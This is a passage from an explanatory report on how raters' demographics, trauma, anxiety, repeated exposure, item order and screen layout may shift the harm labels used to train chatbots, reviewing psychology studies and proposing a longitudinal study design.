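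### Differences within groups

Aroyo and colleagues treat demographic categories as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. If shared experiences make members of a group rate alike, their ratings should be closer to one another's than to those of outsiders. We can check this with Homan and colleagues' model, which estimates both the gaps between groups and the spread of individual raters within them. On the model's scale of strictness, the standard deviation among raters with the same listed characteristics is about 0.90, while the gap between Black and White raters is 0.13.

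The table expresses such gaps as the chance that a randomly chosen member of the first group rates more strictly than a randomly chosen member of the second. A figure of 50% means no difference.

| First person | Second person | Chance that the first is stricter | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 54% | 42–66% |
| Woman | Man | 57% | 49–64% |
| Generation Z | Generation X or older | 67% | 63–71% |
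| White | East Asian | 69% | 58–79% |
| South Asian | White | 81% | 73–88% |

Knowing whether a rater is Black or White, or knowing a rater's gender, predicts general strictness little better than chance. The South Asian figure is much higher, but the model does not account for country. Many of the South Asian raters were probably in India, so the gap may reflect national norms or different ways of using the rating form as much as ethnicity. All these figures measure general strictness, and a group could still react differently to particular items, as in the lynching conversation.

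People with experience of disability also differ widely in strictness. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four people with experience of mobility impairments, neurodiversity, mental illness or low vision rated 175 prompts about disability from 1 to 5 for harm. Their median scores ranged from 2 to 4. Each rater gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own disability, which fits the idea that experience raises perceived harm. But Kim and colleagues give no figures for this pattern, and the four raters ranked the categories of harm almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), which suggests they differed little in what they found worst. Kim and colleagues served as raters themselves and are withholding the individual ratings to protect privacy.

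When pairs of these raters judged 525 chatbot responses as harmful or safe, they disagreed on 143. Agreement was lowest for responses that pitied or glorified disabled people (kappa 0.09, barely above chance). A fifth rater, who had expertise in testing AI systems but no experience of disability, settled the disputes and called 40% of the disputed responses harmful. Kim and colleagues conclude that this rater missed subtle harms. But the fifth rater was only somewhat more lenient than the original raters, whose rate on these responses was 50% because each dispute had one "harmful" and one "safe" label.

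Variation between individuals can also make a group difference look more certain than it is. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) reported that Black raters found online comments significantly more offensive than other racial groups did, and that people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people. Its analysis, like the regressions on ratings of chatbot prompts, had no separate baseline for each rater. When Maurer and colleagues added one for each of the 262 raters, no group effect remained significant. The estimate for Black raters stayed at about 0.18 points on a five-point scale, but its margin of error more than tripled. The difference may be real, but 262 raters were too few to establish it.

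Sap and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and White raters in how offensive they considered tweets in African American English, though they had expected one. The gap was 0.14 standard deviations, so a random member of the stricter group would be stricter than a random member of the other group about 54% of the time.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the error of inferring how a person will rate from their group's average. It is also unsafe to infer from a small gap between groups that experience has little effect on ratings. Suppose 16% of women and 6% of men have been stalked, and each of them, like Ruth, adds 20 points to items about contacting a stalker. The women's average rises by 3.2 points and the men's by 1.2, so the gap is only 2 points, a tenth of the effect of having been stalked.

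## Clinical and laboratory studies of trauma and anxiety

A survey can show that people with Ruth's history rate some items higher, but it can't show whether knowledge or distress raised their ratings. Clinical psychologists have tried to separate the two in patients with anxiety disorders and with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition in which memories of a traumatic event keep intruding and the person stays on guard. They vary the facts and the feelings independently in short scenarios, then ask the patients how dangerous each one is.

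### Emotional reasoning

A person who reasons emotionally feels anxious, takes the feeling as evidence of danger, and judges the situation dangerous. The judgment causes more anxiety, which the person takes as further evidence. *The fallacy of ex-consequentia reasoning and the persistence of PTSD* (2005) describes this as a vicious circle in which people fail to recognize false alarms. *Emotional Reasoning Processes and Dysphoric Mood* defines emotional reasoning as judgment on which feelings have had a disproportionate influence, so a gloomy judgment does not qualify by itself.

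In 1995, Arnoud Arntz and colleagues devised the test that most later studies adapted. Gangemi, Dahò and Mancini (2021), in *Emotional Reasoning and Psychopathology*, describe one of its scripts, which puts the reader in a crowded elevator. Either nothing goes wrong, or the elevator sticks and two people faint. And either the reader suddenly becomes very anxious, or the reader smiles because an attractive acquaintance has fallen into their arms. Participants mark the danger of each of the four versions on a 100-point line. Suppose one participant gives these ratings:

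| | Reader smiles | Reader becomes anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 20 | 45 |
| Elevator sticks, two people faint | 70 | 85 |

Anxiety adds 25 points in the safe version and 15 in the dangerous one. The average, 20, is this participant's score for emotional reasoning. The facts add 50 and 40 points, an average of 45.

In the real experiment, patients with anxiety disorders gave higher danger ratings when the ending mentioned anxiety. The 24 people without a disorder showed almost no such effect and were better at telling safe endings from dangerous ones. The patients did this for all the scripts, including those unrelated to their own disorder. If the same were true of Ruth, feeling anxious would raise her ratings of items unrelated to stalking.

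The elevator script is an imperfect test because the smiling version adds a pleasant event as well as leaving out the anxiety. But both groups read the same endings, so this can't easily explain why only the patients reacted. The groups may also differ less than these results suggest. Gangemi and colleagues cite a later study in which healthy people also used anxiety as evidence, but only in objectively safe scripts.

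### Veterans and witnesses of a train crash

Engelhard et al. (2001), in *Emotion- and intrusion-based reasoning in Vietnam veterans*, gave combat veterans three of these scripts, along with new ones about war experiences that mentioned intrusive memories. The sample was only 15 men with PTSD and 15 without, according to the systematic review *Is there evidence that emotional reasoning processing underlies emotional disorders in adults?* (Paredes-Mealla, Martínez-Borba et al., 2022). Veterans without PTSD based their ratings on the facts in the script. Veterans with PTSD also inferred danger from anxiety and intrusive memories, even when the script contained no objective danger.

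The published test statistics imply that the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in their reaction to anxiety and about 1.05 in their reaction to intrusive memories. These differences are large, but with 15 people in each group, the true values could be as low as 0.2 or 0.3. Further analysis suggested that a sense of lost control explained most of both effects. The veterans with PTSD seem to have found scenarios with anxiety or intrusive memories harder to control, and therefore more dangerous.

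Men who developed PTSD may have differed from other veterans before they went to war. *A longitudinal study of "intrusion-based reasoning" and posttraumatic stress disorder* (Engelhard, van den Hout and colleagues, 2002) came closer to isolating the effect of an event, because whether someone sees a train crash depends little on their character. Within a month of a crash in a Belgian town, the researchers tested 29 residents who had witnessed it and 14 who had not. The witnesses gave higher danger ratings to scripts that mentioned intrusive memories of the crash, but the other residents had no such memories and may have found these scripts harder to imagine. Witnesses who inferred danger from intrusive memories also had more PTSD symptoms, both at the time and 3.5 months later, though this reasoning no longer significantly predicted the later symptoms once the researchers accounted for the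 early ones.

### Changes in mood and ordinary levels of anxiety

Experiments that change people's moods give better evidence of cause. In one that Gangemi and colleagues describe, researchers put healthy participants in a negative mood. Only those with high trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to feel anxious, then judged bad events to be more likely and more severe, whether or not the events concerned them personally. In another experiment, 120 people wrote about a time they had felt guilty, a time they had felt anxious or a neutral event, then judged how badly a burglary would hurt their family. Writing about guilt raised their estimates, mainly among people prone to guilt, but writing about anxiety did not.

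Raters are probably more like non-clinical volunteers than like patients in a clinic, and the evidence from such volunteers is mixed. Paredes-Mealla and colleagues found nine studies of emotional reasoning in adults with emotional disorders or symptoms of them. In one, 34 students with many anxiety symptoms did not reason more emotionally than 44 with few. In another, students gave higher danger ratings when a script mentioned disgust, and the increase was larger among those who feared contamination. Disgust may be a more common reaction to abusive text than anxiety is, so the second result could be more relevant to raters.

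Treatment does not reliably remove emotional reasoning. In a third study from the review, therapy reduced anxiety and depression in 36 patients, but only one of their six emotional reasoning scores fell significantly. A questionnaire about current symptoms could therefore miss raters who still reason this way.

Anxious people also seem to infer danger from precautions. *Behavior as information about threat in anxiety disorders* (van den Hout, Gangemi and colleagues, 2014) compared 90 patients with matched non-patients, using scripts in which the main character either did or did not take precautions. Patients were more likely to treat the precautions as a sign of danger, especially in safe situations. Together with an earlier experiment, the results gave moderate support for this hypothesis, with a Bayes factor of 7.75, meaning that the data were about eight times as probable under it as under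 the alternative. If the effect extends to chatbot responses, an anxious rater might see advice to save an ex-partner's messages and contact a support service as a sign that the user is in serious danger.

### How anxious people read ambiguous material

Interpretation bias is a tendency to read ambiguous material as threatening or negative. It starts from the material, unlike emotional reasoning, which starts from a feeling. *Negative interpretation bias and emotional responses to positive contexts* gives the example of a speaker who sees someone in the audience yawn and concludes that the talk is boring, when the listener may have slept badly.

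Prompts to chatbots are often ambiguous in this way. Someone who asks how to find an old classmate's address might be planning a reunion or stalking the classmate, and the rater has to infer which.

*Interpretation biases in anxiety* (Wurtz, Kunna and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,450 comparisons from 295 samples. The average effect size (Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations) was 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.52. At that size, an anxious person will show a stronger interpretation bias than a non-anxious person about 63% of the time. The difference falls between the gender gap and the age gap in how strictly people rate chatbot safety.

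The meta-analysis is more relevant to raters than the work on emotional reasoning because its effect was about as large in people without a diagnosis as in patients. The effect was also larger for verbal and for negative material, and most items in harmlessness data are both. It was larger still for material related to the person's own disorder, which suggests that the shifts depend on content. *Interpretation bias across body dysmorphic, social anxiety and generalized anxiety disorder* also found the bias in several disorders, with content that varied by disorder.

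Interpretation bias may be present before anxiety. *Do cognitive biases prospectively predict anxiety and depression?* (Vos, Nieto and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of studies that followed people over time, found that interpretation bias predicted later symptoms. This makes it more plausible that some of the survey respondents who reported harassment were already quick to see hostility.

### Neutral and charged items

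If trauma made people judge everything more negatively, they would rate neutral material more harshly too. Sachschal, Woodward and Ehlers (2018), in *Appraisal Biases About Strangers in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, tested this with 22 people with PTSD and 26 who had never experienced a traumatic event. Participants saw photographs of 60 strangers with neutral expressions and rated each one's kindness from 1 to 7, knowing only the person's name. They then learned something good or bad about the person, such as that they volunteered in a homeless shelter or spat at someone, and rated the person again.

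| Average kindness rating | PTSD | No trauma |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| After a good deed | 5.26 | 5.31 |
| After a bad deed | 2.61 | 2.80 |

The group with PTSD did not at first rate strangers as less kind than the other group did. After a bad deed, the PTSD group's ratings fell by 1.60 points, compared with 1.29 in the other group. After a good deed, they rose by 1.05 points, compared with 1.22. This difference in pattern was statistically significant, although neither comparison was significant by itself. Part of the PTSD group's larger fall comes from its slightly higher starting point. A developer would collect the ratings rather than the changes in them, and after a bad deed the two groups' ratings differed by only 0.19 points, which could be due to chance.

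The comparison group had no trauma, so the results can't separate the effects of PTSD from those of trauma in general or depression, which was also more common in the PTSD group. Sachschal and colleagues add that questions about trust or danger might have revealed a bias that a question about kindness did not.

A larger study, *Emotional Processing in PTSD* (Wolf, Miller and McKinney, 2009), found a similar pattern with emotionally charged material. In it, 49 veterans with PTSD and 75 without viewed photographs, some of combat in Vietnam. Those with PTSD reacted to the unpleasant pictures with stronger negative emotions. However, they were rating their own feelings, and a person can find a picture very upsetting without judging it more harmful than other people do.

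If these results carry over to labeling, raters with PTSD should score neutral items about the same as other raters and charged items somewhat higher. Anxious raters should also give ambiguous items higher scores, because they are more likely to assume a threatening explanation. Pairwise comparisons would not remove these shifts, because they depend on the content of each item.

In the experiments by Arntz and colleagues, patients gave higher danger ratings even to safe scripts, which seems to contradict the prediction for neutral items. But those scripts described the reader as anxious, while the photographs of strangers gave participants no reason to feel anxious. A neutral item might therefore still get a higher rating from someone who is already upset, for example by the previous item.

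### The breadth of harm concepts

People who are equally calm can still disagree about what counts as harm. The psychologists Nick Haslam, Melanie McGrath and colleagues study this by asking people whether borderline cases count as, for example, bullying, prejudice or trauma. Someone with a broad concept of bullying accepts milder cases than someone with a narrow one. In their surveys, people with broader concepts tended to be more liberal and to feel more concern for others.

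A rater with broad concepts of harm would call more borderline items harmful. This looks like a threshold shift in the data but is not caused by distress. The surveys of raters only partly fit this idea. Valuing the protection of others remained a predictor in one reanalysis, but liberal raters gave lower harm ratings to chatbot prompts. Broad concepts of bullying or prejudice may have little effect on how a rater judges a request for dangerous information. Concepts may also broaden as harmful cases become rare.

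### From personal danger to harm labels

None of these experiments had people label text as harmful or safe, so applying the results to raters is an extrapolation. The biggest difference is who is in danger, since Arntz and colleagues asked participants to judge the events as if they were happening to them. *Feelings-As-Embodied Information* suggests that anxious patients may simply have imagined the anxious feelings more vividly, and a rater asked about harm to a chatbot's users has less reason to imagine being in the scene.

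The fears of people with PTSD are also largely about themselves. In *‘If I am Reminded of my Trauma, I will …’*, Kooistra, van Minnen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 patients to rate, from 0 to 100, how concerned they were about things that might happen when they were reminded of their trauma. On average, they were most concerned about being unable to think (66), followed by becoming a victim again or being in danger (60). An item about stalking could leave Ruth unable to concentrate without changing her opinion of how much it would harm someone else. The mood experiments give some reason to expect an effect on judgments about other people, though, because a bad mood raised estimates of impersonal risks and guilt raised estimates of harm to a participant's family.

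The research on emotional reasoning is also limited. Paredes-Mealla and colleagues note that most of it comes from a few research groups in the Netherlands and Australia, that samples are often small, and that nobody has systematically validated the scenarios.

Even if interpretation bias carried over in full to rating, its effect on a panel would be small. Suppose raters' average scores for ambiguous items have a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale. An effect size of 0.48 would then put anxious raters about 5 points above the rest. If one rater in ten is anxious, the panel's average rises by half a point, which would rarely change a label. A 5-point difference could change many more labels when a single person rates each item, or when a few people supply most of the data, as they did for Anthropic's early assistant.

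## Studies of repeated exposure and desensitization

Repeated exposure to harmful material at work could weaken raters' reactions to it, which psychologists call desensitization, or strengthen them, which they call sensitization. Content moderators, who decide which posts a platform should remove, often have 10 to 30 seconds per decision and sometimes make thousands of decisions in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. People who label harmful outputs for AI developers may also read them for hours.

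### Feelings, moral judgments and labels

Suppose Ruth spends six months rating threats. The threats may stop upsetting her, which is a change in feeling. She may come to think that sending a threat is less wrong, which is a change in moral judgment. Or she may label threats "harmful" less often. Only the labels reach the reward model, and they don't necessarily reflect her feelings or moral views. For example, she can read a threat calmly and still label it harmful because the guidelines define threats as harmful.

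In an experiment reported in *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 80 people moderated comments for a fictional news site. Three of the four groups used software that edited the comments. One version hid the group a comment attacked, another softened its wording, and the third did both and let the moderator reveal the original. These three groups rated the comments as less severe than the control group did, but the researchers detected no difference in fatigue or negative emotion. Moderation accuracy was also similar, between 0.75 and 0.80 in every group. With about 20 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in emotion. The edited comments were also milder to read, so the lower severity ratings don't show that the raters had changed.

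### Experiments with hate speech

Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018), in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, combined two national surveys in Poland with a laboratory experiment. In one survey, 1,007 adults rated the offensiveness of six examples of hate speech on a seven-point scale and reported how often they came across hate speech. Those who saw it more often seemed less sensitive to it. The other survey, of 682 teenagers, found the same pattern, which fits the odds ratio of 0.780 for witnesses of toxic comments. Neither the surveys nor that figure can show whether the exposure caused the lower ratings.

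The Journalist's Resource (2017) describes an experiment in which 39 students read hateful comments in an online forum and 36 read harmless ones. All the students then said whether they would accept members of minorities as neighbors, coworkers or relatives, and rated how offensive the hateful comments were. Those who had already read the hateful comments found them significantly less offensive and were more prejudiced.

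This experiment is more relevant to raters than most because an offensiveness rating is close to a harm label. But the exposed students were rating comments they had seen minutes earlier, so they may have become used to those comments rather than to hate speech in general. The control group had seen harmless comments first, and the contrast may have made the hateful ones seem worse. That could explain the difference between the groups even if the exposed students were not desensitized.

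Soral and colleagues think that people who become less sensitive to hate speech come to view its victims more negatively and keep a greater distance from them. If so, the effect of long exposure on a rater's scores would depend on content, with scores falling most for items about the groups that hate speech targets. But in one survey, people who saw hate speech more often were less prejudiced after the researchers controlled for lower sensitivity. This result fits the account poorly, and they could not explain it.

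*Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes later Polish experiments that used new material for the ratings. In the first, 489 heterosexual adults listened to short recordings, supposedly to test audio software. Some heard neutral statements about gay people, while others heard an anti-gay slur that the researchers said came from either a pride parade or an unspecified public gathering. All then rated new recordings of anti-gay hate speech. Conservatives and moderates who had heard the slur in the pride setting rated these recordings as less offensive than those who had heard neutral statements. The effect was not significant among liberals. A second experiment with 242 conservatives found the same effect.

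The recordings were new, so familiarity with particular items can't explain this result. Contrast with the neutral statements might explain it, but that should have affected liberals too, unless their ratings were already near the top of the scale. If the political difference is real, exposure to the same items could increase disagreement among the raters on a politically mixed panel.

The researchers also measured mood in 181 gay participants, and reclaimed slurs lowered it about as much as ordinary hate speech did. Similar recordings therefore made some listeners less sensitive to hate speech and others more distressed.

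*When Hatred Becomes Mundane*, Langenkamp's thesis at the University of Oslo, directly tested the prediction that repeated statements would seem less offensive than new ones. Participants in the United States read half of a set of offensive statements, then rated the whole set on a seven-point scale. The main analyses did not support the prediction. Participants did rate later statements as less offensive than earlier ones within the session, an effect that experiments on item order examine more closely. In one of the studies, Langenkamp also asked about previous exposure and, unlike Soral and colleagues, found no relationship with the ratings.

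### Repeated reports of wrongdoing

*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) found, in seven experiments with 3,301 participants, that people judge a bad deed less severely after reading the same description of it repeatedly. In the laboratory experiments, only minutes passed between readings.

Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, tested whether the effect holds in daily life. They sent 607 people in the United States five news headlines a day by text message for 15 days. Eight of the headlines were false reports of corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On day 16, participants rated how unethical the behavior was in these eight headlines and eight new ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Counting this last reading, they had seen each repeated headline 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. The researchers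 rotated the headlines between participants so that differences between stories would not affect the comparison.

The repeated headlines averaged 79.40 and the new ones 80.85. Repetition lowered scores by an estimated 1.43 points, about half the 3-point drop in similar laboratory experiments. If a rater's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a 1.43-point drop would move only about 1.4% of items below a cutoff of 50.

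More repetition lowered the ratings further, but by less each time. In the researchers' model, the rating falls by 0.80 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of views:

change in rating = −0.80 × ln(number of views)

Each doubling of the number of readings therefore lowers the rating by about 0.55 points, so a headline is rated about 2.2 points lower on its 16th reading than on its first. Raters seldom see the same item 16 times, but they may see hundreds of similar ones. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to extend to different descriptions of the same wrongdoing, but they did not test this.

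Participants also reported how angry each headline made them feel. Lower anger accounted for 0.97 points of the drop in the unethicality ratings, and a sense that the behavior was less unusual accounted for 0.25. This supports the idea that weaker feelings lead to milder moral judgments, though the analysis can't prove causation. Participants were not applying guidelines or deciding whether to flag anything, so the experiment doesn't show whether repeated exposure would also change labels.

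Repetition had a larger effect on belief. On a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), the average rating rose from 47.33 for new headlines to 51.12 for repeated ones, although all the headlines were false. Familiarity may therefore distort misinformation labels more than cruelty labels.

### Changes over two months in Austria

For *Too much of what?*, Meerson, Koban and Matthes (2024) surveyed Austrians aged 16 and over in summer 2023 and again about two months later. They asked about three kinds of online hate: incivility (such as vulgar language), intolerance (discriminatory statements) and threats. As Barr explains in a University of Vienna article, people who encountered incivility more often became less supportive of moderating it. Support for action against intolerance and threats stayed high even among people who saw them often. People with more exposure to any of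 the three kinds were more likely to respond directly, for example by arguing back in a comment.

These answers concern policy and behavior. A person can find a vulgar comment as rude as ever and still decide that platforms should take no action. If harm labels followed the same pattern, experienced raters would become lenient about swearing but not about threats. A single adjustment for each rater's general strictness would not correct for this change.

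The finding about direct responses conflicts with other research. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a systematic review, cites studies in which bystanders who often saw hate became desensitized and intervened less. The disagreement may come partly from differences in what the studies count as intervening, since arguing with a stranger takes more commitment than reporting a post.

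Judging hate speech may also affect people differently from simply seeing it. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* predicted that people who read hateful posts in a moderation-style task would become less tolerant of them, partly because the task makes the problem more noticeable. On that reasoning, raters could become stricter with experience even if ordinary social media users become more lenient.

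### Accounts from people who do the work

In interviews for *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*, police staff said the material upset them at first but that repeated exposure quickly dulled their reactions. One investigator had felt physically sick but after a few weeks felt almost nothing, and said "I would happily eat sandwiches while doing it". Strong reactions returned only with new kinds of material. Two participants were uncomfortable with the change, and there was concern in the interviews that it might alter staff's sense of right and wrong.

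If raters label by how they feel, this pattern would distort pairwise comparisons as well as single ratings. A rater who has read thousands of insults but few instructions for stalking might judge the stalking response worse than the insulting one partly because it is less familiar.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* cites research suggesting that content moderators also become desensitized as a natural way of coping, and applies it to people who try to provoke AI models into harmful behavior. It also describes how moderators deliberately try to strengthen their protective reactions to distressing events in everyday life while keeping an emotional distance at work. Some of Park and colleagues' participants said that the softened text helped keep them from coming to see hateful views as normal.

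These accounts are good evidence that feelings change, and the police interviews suggest that moral judgment may change too. They are weak evidence about whether labels change, because an investigator who can eat lunch while looking at a disturbing image may still classify it as before, and people have trouble noticing slow changes in their own standards.

### Well-being surveys in two DeepMind projects

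DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked raters in two projects whether work involving harmful language affected their well-being more than similar work without it. In the first, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), contractors judged the toxicity of text from language models. In the second, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), raters helped train Sparrow, a chatbot with a set of written rules. Some tried to make Sparrow break a rule, and others read finished conversations and judged whether it had broken one.

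| Task | What the researchers counted | Share reporting a worse effect |
|---|---|---|
| Judging toxic text | Each rater's most negative answer | 62.3% |
| Judging Sparrow's conversations | 209 raters | 6.2% |
| Provoking Sparrow | 533 completed surveys | 2.3% |

The 62.3% consists of 30.2% who answered "much more" and 32.1% who answered "a bit more". Raters usually answered several times, after their first 100 annotations and then about every 2 hours and 45 minutes, and one negative answer was enough to include a rater in the total. This raises the figure but probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If each answer had a 6.2% chance of being negative, a rater would need to answer about 15 times, over roughly 40 hours of rating, to have a 62.3% chance of giving at least one negative answer. It would take longer if a person's answers tend to resemble one another.

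The amount of harmful language raters saw also differed between the projects. In pilots where raters tried to provoke Sparrow, 106 of 120 said they had seen none. Glaese and colleagues suggest that raters benefited from a mix of harmful and harmless topics and from being able to skip tasks, but they did not test this and warn against comparing the projects directly. Welbl and colleagues had also let raters opt out or divide their time with other work, so being allowed to stop cannot be the whole explanation.

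The surveys measured raters' feelings, but skipping items can change the data even if no rater's standards change. Two of Sparrow's raters skipped a conversation about sexual content because it made them uncomfortable. If Ruth skips every item about stalking, the data no longer include the extra 20 points she gives those items. Letting raters skip items to protect them can therefore lower the average harm rating for the items that upset some of them most.

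### How to measure changes in labels

*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators for 18 months, but the outcome was their self-reported well-being. The literature lacks a study that follows professional raters for months while they re-rate a fixed set of items.

To study desensitization in raters, researchers could prepare 400 test items before the raters' first shift, ranging from harmless to severe, and divide them into four matched sets of 100. Each rater would judge one set at the start and the others after one, three and six months. Raters would agree in advance that test items would appear unannounced among the ordinary ones. No rater would see an item twice, which avoids the moral repetition effect. Different raters would get the sets in different orders, so every item would get ratings from both new and experienced raters.

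The instructions for the test items would have to stay the same throughout, because a change in company policy can look like a change in the raters. Raters would label every item as harmful or safe. For a random selection of items, they would then rate how wrong the content was and how it made them feel. Asking these questions after the label, and only sometimes, would limit their influence on later labels.

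The researchers would also need a comparison group, since news events and practice can change ratings. They could randomly assign half of the new raters to harmful material and half to harmless material such as spam, then swap the groups after three months. Comparing the groups at three months would show the effect of exposure, and later tests would show whether sensitivity returns after a break. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms* cites evidence that encouraging empathy can restore sensitivity to hate speech, so recovery is plausible.

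The most distressed raters might quit first, so the analysis should compare each rater's later ratings with their earlier ones, adjust for differences between the sets of items rated, and report separately on raters who quit.

Smaller shifts take more raters to detect. Suppose a rater's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the true changes over three months vary between raters with a standard deviation of 5. With 100 items per test, about 21 raters in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the groups. Detecting the 1.43-point shift that Pillai and colleagues found would take about 250 in each. Roughly 20 people supplied most of the data for Anthropic's early assistant, and a study of a workforce like that could reliably detect only shifts of about 7 points or more.

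## Experiments on order, anchoring and contrast

Ruth took 8 points off a piece of relationship advice because she had just read instructions for making a nerve agent. Psychologists call this contrast, where an item seems less like the ones before it than it would alone. In assimilation, it seems more like them. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example of each. People look short next to someone very tall (contrast), and one crooked politician can make the others look crooked too (assimilation). Both effects can appear within minutes, so a rater who grows lenient over a long shift may be comparing each item with the last few rather than becoming desensitized.

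### Fifty tweets in a row

Beck and colleagues analyzed labels from 908 people in the United States recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. The researchers randomly divided 3,000 tweets into batches of 50. Each person marked the tweets in one batch that contained hate speech or offensive language.

People applied the "hate speech" and "offensive" labels less often as they went on. With each further tweet, the chance of a "hate speech" label fell by 0.057 percentage points and that of an "offensive" label by 0.090. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive. Overall, people marked about 30% of tweets as hate speech and 56% as offensive, so the drop is small but not trivial. Nobody labeled more than 50 tweets, so the data can't show whether the decline continues, levels off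 or reverses over a full working day.

Each tweet's position was random, so the later tweets should have been no milder than the earlier ones, although Beck and colleagues allow that the randomization may have gone wrong. The decline stayed about the same when they adjusted for differences between raters or between batches. It was less consistent across the five versions of the labeling screen. They tested each of the two labels in each version, and the decline was statistically significant in five of the ten tests. All ten estimates showed a decline, however, and each test used only a fifth of the data.

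Beck and colleagues think fatigue or boredom is the most likely cause of the decline. Contrast could also cause it, because another crude tweet may look ordinary after dozens of them. Their data can't separate the two explanations, because everyone who labeled a batch saw its tweets in the same order. For example, all 15 raters of the tweet in position 40 saw it after the same 39 tweets. If few of them flagged it, the tweet may be mild, the raters may have been tired, or tweet 39 may have been so vicious that tweet 40 looked harmless.

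If each rater had seen the tweets in a different order, the researchers could have compared ratings of the same tweet, in the same position, after different neighbors. Any difference would be contrast or assimilation. They would still need to vary the batches, for example by giving some raters mostly mild tweets, because tiredness and the number of crude tweets already seen both grow with position. Fatigue should lower the number of flags late in both mild and crude batches, whereas contrast should make raters more likely to flag a borderline tweet among mild ones.

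### The layout of the screen

In an experiment on screen design, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023, *Annotation Sensitivity*) randomly assigned people to five versions of a labeling task, all with the same tweets and definitions.

| Screen design | Marked as hate speech | Marked as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
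| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Whole batch for hate speech, then again for offensive | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Whole batch for offensive, then again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The choice of design changed the rate of each label by about 7 points, more than the decline over 50 tweets. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, and Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common design in practice because it takes the fewest clicks.

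In the two designs with separate passes through the batch, raters used each label less when it came in the second pass. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second pass. The raters had also already read every tweet once, and Effron's experiments on repeated reports of wrongdoing give reason to expect milder judgments on a second reading.

The researchers then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each design, using BERT, a language model that developers often adapt to sort text. They scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on positive and negative cases. Guessing would score 50%. On a test set that pooled labels from all five designs, the offensive language classifiers scored between 77.2% and 80.2%, and the one trained on labels from the single-screen design scored lowest. The hate speech classifiers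 scored between 68.1% and 70.4%.

The classifiers agreed with one another more than the raters did. For hate speech, the majority labels from any two designs had an alpha of 0.48 to 0.60, while the predictions of any two classifiers had an alpha of 0.75 to 0.84. Each majority label came from a panel of three raters, and two such panels would often disagree even with identical screens. Training seems to have removed much of that random disagreement, but it would not remove a design's tendency to produce more "yes" answers, because that tendency affects the whole training set.

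A classifier trained on labels from one design did no better on test labels from that design than on test labels from the others. If each design had given raters a different idea of what hate speech is, the classifier should have done better on labels from its own design. The designs may instead have changed how readily raters said "yes" and how carefully they worked.

### One label and the next

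A developer that recorded the order of items can check its existing data for carry-over between them by correlating each of a rater's labels with that rater's previous label. If items arrive in random order and nothing carries over, the correlation should be close to zero. A positive correlation suggests assimilation or a habit of repeating the same label, while a negative one suggests contrast or a belief that three "harmful" labels in a row can't be right.

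*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) examined three crowdsourced datasets and found clear evidence of sequence effects in both directions. A low-quality item could raise or lower the score of the next one. Opposite effects can cancel in an average, so a correlation near zero between consecutive scores across the whole workforce could hide some raters who repeat their scores and others who alternate. A developer should therefore calculate the correlation for each rater separately.

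### When harmful cases become rare

Contrast with a single item affects judgment only briefly, but judgments can also shift when the whole mix of items changes. As clear cases disappear, people tend to stretch a label to cover milder ones, as Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). They call this effect prevalence-induced concept change.

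In the experiment closest to harm labeling, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Other people had rated the proposals beforehand, and the researchers sorted them into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that would make them itch and tell them it was a remedy for itching. For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other half, the share of unethical proposals fell to about 4% after the first 96. By the end, these students rejected ambiguous proposals more often than at the start, while the students with a constant mix did not.

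Another 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. When the share of faces from the threatening half of the scale fell from 50% to 6%, the students began to see milder faces as threatening.

Levari and colleagues tested warnings and payment only in a simpler task, in which students said whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. Telling students that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent the effect. In another experiment, they asked some students to keep their answers consistent and also offered $10 to each of the five most consistent. Payment reduced the shift by about 30% (a coefficient of 15.3, against 22.0 with no instruction). Students who were asked to be consistent but not offered money had a larger shift, at 27.8. It is unknown whether payment would reduce the shift more in moral judgments, where people can at least state their reasons.

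The effect also ran in reverse, with students calling fewer borderline dots blue when blue dots became more common. A rater who moves from general chat to a queue full of threats might become lenient about borderline threats for the same reason, which could be mistaken for desensitization. Returning the rater to general chat should undo much of this change, but not a lasting loss of sensitivity.

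### Carry-over, self-correction and rank

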